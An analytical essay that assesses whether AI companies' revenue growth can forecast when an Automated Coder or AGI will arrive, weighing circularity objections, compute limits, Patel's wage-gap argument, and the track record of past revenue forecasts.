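The group put the best model at 161 points in August 2026 and progress at 15 points a year, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth. Epoch AI measured 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies 8.6-fold growth. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow and gave median estimates of 5- to 7-fold, so in effect they assume that a tenfold increase in revenue now takes about 18 to 21 points instead of 15.

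A rough check gives a tenfold increase in the leading company's run rate for every 17 points, which is close to that range. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, when OpenAI led the industry with a run rate of about $5.5 billion. By August 2026, the best score was 18 points higher and the leader, Anthropic, had a run rate of $65 billion, almost 12 times as much.

The method also requires guessing the leading company's revenue when it first builds an Automated Coder. If revenue grows sixfold a year from $65 billion, a guess of $300 billion gives a date in mid-2027, $1 trillion gives early 2028 and $10 trillion gives spring 2029. The revenue data so far don't show which guess is right.

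The forecasters give more weight to a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, estimated in August that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. For the revenue method to give the same date, the leading company would need revenue of between $1 trillion and $2 trillion a year by then.

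In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) combined forecasts based on uplift, task horizons and revenue, then adjusted the result by judgement. They prefer uplift because they have a clearer idea of what level of uplift corresponds to full automation. Task horizons also have an advantage over revenue because they measure coding ability directly. Revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and it may not keep rising exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

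| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing beliefs may have unconsciously influenced their choices. The revenue method is especially easy to match to the others, because plausible guesses about the revenue threshold can produce any date from 2027 to 2029.

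### Size and computing power as limits

Revenue growth normally slows as companies get larger. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ on fast-growing software companies suggest that each doubling of revenue cuts the growth rate by a third to a half. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing by about 180% a year in autumn 2026. If each doubling cut that rate by a third, their combined revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2029 and $10 trillion around 2038. If each doubling cut it by half, they would reach $1 trillion in 2030 but $10 trillion only around 2060.

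So even with a normal slowdown, a trillion-dollar business would still be possible within four years. The date for $10 trillion, which matters more for transformative AI, becomes almost impossible to predict.

There are good reasons to doubt that ICONIQ's pattern for software companies applies exactly to AI, but they don't imply that growth will never slow, and in late 2026 it did. The usual argument is that AI has already broken the pattern. The two companies' combined growth should have fallen from 210% in 2024 to around 100% or less in 2025, but it rose to 370%. AI also has an unusually large potential market, because it could in principle do any work that people do.

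Computing power sets another limit. A company's AI revenue is

revenue = computing power × share used to serve customers × revenue per unit of that computing

If a company's computing power triples in a year, its revenue can grow tenfold only if the share of chips serving customers, multiplied by the revenue from each of those chips, grows 3.3-fold. A company that goes from using half its chips for customers to using all of them doubles that share, but can do so only once. After that, revenue can grow faster than computing power only if the company earns more from each chip.

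Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, to $2.08, before falling to $1.72 in the third. The company has committed to about $70 billion of purchases, mostly computing, for the twelve months from October 2026. At the third quarter's ratio, that would support about $120 billion of revenue, less than twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. For revenue to grow tenfold, Anthropic would have to sign many more computing contracts or earn almost six times as much from each dollar of computing.

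Better models could make that possible. If an hour of computing costs $3 and does work that an engineer would charge $100 for, customers could pay several times today's price and still save money. But they would pay that much only if no competitor sold similar work for less, and competitors have so far matched each other's models within months.

That competition is also a reason to extrapolate several companies' combined revenue instead of one company's. Tenfold annual growth would take Anthropic's revenue to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 and $10 trillion a year later, while one projection puts OpenAI's at $250 billion and then $800 billion. If Anthropic earned that much more from each chip, OpenAI would make more money by leasing its chips to Anthropic than by using them itself.

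### Whether the argument is circular

Critics of the one-company extrapolation argued in 2026 that the forecaster mistakes assumed growth for evidence. The forecaster assumes that revenue will reach $10 trillion, observes that only AGI could earn so much, and concludes that AGI is coming. By the same reasoning, a puppy that has doubled in size over the past few weeks must be a mutant, because at that rate it will soon be as big as a house, and only a mutant could be that big.

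The critics have a good point about probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2029, and that no company could earn $10 trillion without it, must also think the chance of a company earning that much by 2029 is at most 5%. Extrapolating revenue growth to $10 trillion gives this person no reason to change their estimate, because the dispute is about whether the trend will continue.

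Defenders reply that puppies are a poor comparison because we know from earlier dogs that puppies stop growing, but nobody has watched an earlier AI industry mature. They also say the argument is no longer circular if it drops the word AGI and instead claims that AI is on course to take over large parts of the economy within a few years.

Both sides can be right, because past growth is evidence even though projected growth is not. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 10%, and the growth of 2024–2026 was three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. The sceptic should then raise the estimate to 25%. If ordinary AI products made that growth equally likely in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10%.

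The dispute is therefore about that factor of three. One argument for a high number is that AI companies have repeatedly found new successful products, first chatbots and then coding agents, while most companies find one and then level off. One argument for a low number is that much of the recent growth came from programming. As a rough guess, if the world has 30 million programmers who earn an average of $50,000 a year, their wages total $1.5 trillion. AI companies could then earn several times what they earn now by helping programmers, without getting much better at anything else. Growth spread across many occupations would be stronger evidence that AGI is near.

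### Absurd extrapolations

Another objection is that extrapolating any steady growth rate far enough gives an absurd result. Sales at the American sandwich chain Jersey Mike's rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025, or about 16% a year. At that rate they would exceed current US GDP in 60 years, but this is no reason to expect the chain to transform the economy. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in April 2026. Another six years at the same pace would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's annual output.

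The world economy has grown by 3% to 4% a year for decades, and AI revenue can't keep multiplying unless that growth speeds up. At least one of the two trends must therefore end, but the charts alone can't show which. To predict which, forecasters need a theory of why revenue is growing.

Extrapolations from AI revenue do have a theory behind them, which is that better models bring in more revenue, and that revenue pays for the computing to build still better ones. No similar loop links selling sandwiches to replacing other industries. The theory can also fail in specific ways, for example if new models stop attracting new kinds of customers. But most of the support for it comes from measurements of what the models can do, so the argument depends less on revenue than the extrapolations suggest.

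A long extrapolation is also less reliable than a short one. The sandwich chain would have to keep its growth rate for 60 years, twenty times as long as the three years of data. You and Bye's calculation needs fast growth to continue for about six more years, roughly twice as long as it has lasted so far. Predicting next year's revenue from the past three years is fairly ordinary, and most of the doubt concerns the years after that.

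### How much today's AI could earn

High revenue may not require AGI. Walmart took in about $700 billion last year and Toyota about $330 billion, so revenue above $100 billion is weak evidence about a company's technology. Walmart passes part of its revenue on to suppliers, and its growth often takes sales from other shops, whereas AI companies sell work that nobody could buy before. Even so, the lower end of the $100 billion to $10 trillion range looks too low.

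The harder case is AI that is only slightly better than today's but spreads through the whole economy over ten years. It might be excellent at law, medicine and engineering but unable to do physical work or run a research programme. Customers already spend trillions of dollars a year on those professions, so such an AI could conceivably earn trillions too. Revenue of $10 trillion in 2036 would therefore be weaker evidence of AGI than the same revenue in 2029.

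Some defenders of the extrapolation accept this and limit their claim to the next few years. Firms would need years to build products around today's models, replace their old systems and drive slower competitors out of business. If one company earned $10 trillion by 2029, there would have been too little time for all this, and the more likely explanation would be an AI that can take on almost any office job with little preparation.

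The revenue target could also be lower than most people assume, because customers usually pay less for AI than it is worth to them. Suppose knowledge workers around the world earn $30 trillion a year and AI could do all of their work. If customers got $3.50 of value for each dollar they spent, AI companies would earn about $8.6 trillion a year. If strong competition raised that value to $10, the companies would earn $3 trillion, a tenth of the wages for the work AI replaced.

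### The gap between AI revenue and wages

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, uses the level of revenue to argue that AGI is not imminent. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he rejects the common explanation that firms just need time to adopt AI, calling it "cope". He thinks that if models were as capable as human workers, they would spread through firms very quickly.

Patel compares adopting AI with hiring. Skilled immigrants find useful work in a new country without waiting decades for the economy to reorganize around them. He argues that a human-like AI should be even easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers also can't be sure a new hire will be good, but they could copy an AI that had already proved itself. If such an AI existed, firms would gladly spend trillions of dollars a year on tokens. AI companies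 earn far less than that, so he concludes that their models still lack something essential.

He thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. In his example, a biologist has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher tells her that a model could easily learn this with training. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her work involves hundreds of other small judgements. Building a training programme for each would cost more than it saved, while a human assistant would learn each one from a few corrections.

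OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $30 billion when Patel wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, below knowledge workers' wages, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. He exaggerated the gap, since 10,000 times $30 billion is $300 trillion, well over twice the world's annual output. The table assumes wages of $30 trillion. Anthropic has used the same figure for the size of its potential market, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026).

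| Revenue | $bn a year | Wages divided by revenue | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, December 2025 | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | 130 | 230 | 2.4 |
| Whole generative AI industry, August 2026 | 200 | 150 | 2.2 |

The gap is still enormous, so Patel's conclusion about today's models still holds after the correction. His forecast has been less accurate. He expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but the two largest would pass $200 billion in spring 2027 even if they kept growing at the slower pace of autumn 2026. He also wrote that models were becoming more useful only at the rate that people with long timelines predicted, but revenue more than quadrupled over the next ten months.

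Part of that growth supports his view of adoption, though. When coding agents became good enough in late 2025, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in a single quarter. Firms evidently didn't need decades to start paying for something that worked, so slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for low revenue elsewhere.

But programmers may be unusually quick to adopt new tools. They can install an agent themselves and test its work within minutes. A hospital has to settle who is liable for mistakes and who may see patients' records, however good the AI is. Immigrants face similar barriers in such jobs. A foreign doctor, for example, may wait years for a licence. Patel's comparison therefore works best for jobs with few rules about who may do them.

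The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how long it will last. An AI that could do 90% of every job, but always needed a person for the rest, might earn only a small fraction of those workers' wages. One more advance could let it do whole jobs, and revenue might jump. Low revenue shows that AI can't yet replace most knowledge workers, but it doesn't show how soon it will be able to.

Tracking revenue from models that have stopped improving could separate the two explanations. If spending on an old model kept rising, slow adoption would explain much of the gap. If spending rose only when a better model appeared, capability would be the main limit. AI companies have these figures but don't publish them in a usable form.

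### How revenue forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly predicted too little revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which describes a very fast path to AGI, projected $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

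People who take short timelines seriously made the same error. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, credits the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford with very accurate predictions for 2025, except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Cotra predicted a combined total of about $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. Some of her error came from the survey she answered, which put 2024 revenue at $4.5 billion when it was probably closer to $6.4 billion.

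The companies also underestimated their own revenue. In *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in 2025 that Anthropic should easily beat its "base case" projection of around $2 billion for the year, and Anthropic went on to book $4.6 billion.

| Forecast | Predicted run rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for the end of 2025 | $17bn for three companies | $30.5bn |
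| *AI 2027*, for September 2026 | $38bn for the leading company | About $65bn |
| Superforecasters, for the end of 2026 | $90bn for OpenAI and Anthropic | $100bn by July |
| Todd, for the end of 2026 | $225bn for the leading companies | About $130bn at the end of October |
| FutureSearch, for mid-2027 | $100bn for OpenAI | About $50bn in November 2026 |

Some forecasts look too high. Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion will be, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to grow by more than 70% in the last two months of the year to reach it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped to write *AI 2027*, explained in early 2025 how OpenAI could reach $100 billion by mid-2027. OpenAI would now have to double its revenue in about seven months, after two months without growth, though Anthropic may well reach $100 billion by then. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays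 a TechCrunch report from October that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below an earlier projection.

Whether revenue appears to be on track can also depend on when it is assessed. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a path that included AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. In spring 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged revenue to be well behind that path. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion that summer.

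This record is a reason to take high forecasts more seriously than most people did in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because all of these forecasts covered three years or less and most covered the same burst of growth. Forecasters tend to expect growth to continue at its recent pace or slow a little, so they will guess too low when growth speeds up, as it did in 2025 and early 2026, and too high when it slows.

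Professional investors still expect a sharp slowdown. In spring 2026, an analyst at the bank HSBC projected that Anthropic would earn $241 billion in 2030, and the investment firm Coatue projected $200 billion in 2031. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing at its autumn 2026 pace, it would pass $200 billion around the end of 2027 and $241 billion in early 2028. Anthropic would then reach HSBC's figure about two years early and Coatue's at least three years early, but its revenue would still equal only about 0.2% of the world's income.

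### Models that earn nothing

A company can't earn revenue from a model it hasn't released. Anthropic began using its model Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, so for six weeks its most capable model contributed to research but not to sales. An AI that automated AI research could do most of its important work before any customer paid for it.

Revenue and capability seem to have diverged in this way in autumn 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of their August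 model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

All of these forecasters now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They reached these dates by extrapolating AI's research judgement, its effect on researchers' productivity and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that it automates, and none of the methods they list uses revenue.

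Someone who watched only revenue that autumn would have moved the date in the opposite direction, because Anthropic's growth had slowed to well below the 5- to 7-fold a year that the same group had assumed in August. Either signal could be misleading. METR's estimate has a wide range, and some of the evidence behind the new forecasts comes from AI companies' employees, who may overrate how much AI helps them. Revenue growth could have slowed because of competition or a shortage of chips, even if the models were improving quickly.

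Faster research could even cause the slowdown. A company short of computing power has to divide its chips between customers and its own researchers. If its best internal model made research much more productive, it would have good reason to give the researchers more chips, and its sales would then grow more slowly just as its AI was improving fastest. Anthropic's computing bill rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026 while its revenue rose 47%. Either a shift of chips to research or the high prices Anthropic was paying for short-term computing could explain the gap, and the published accounts don't separate the two.
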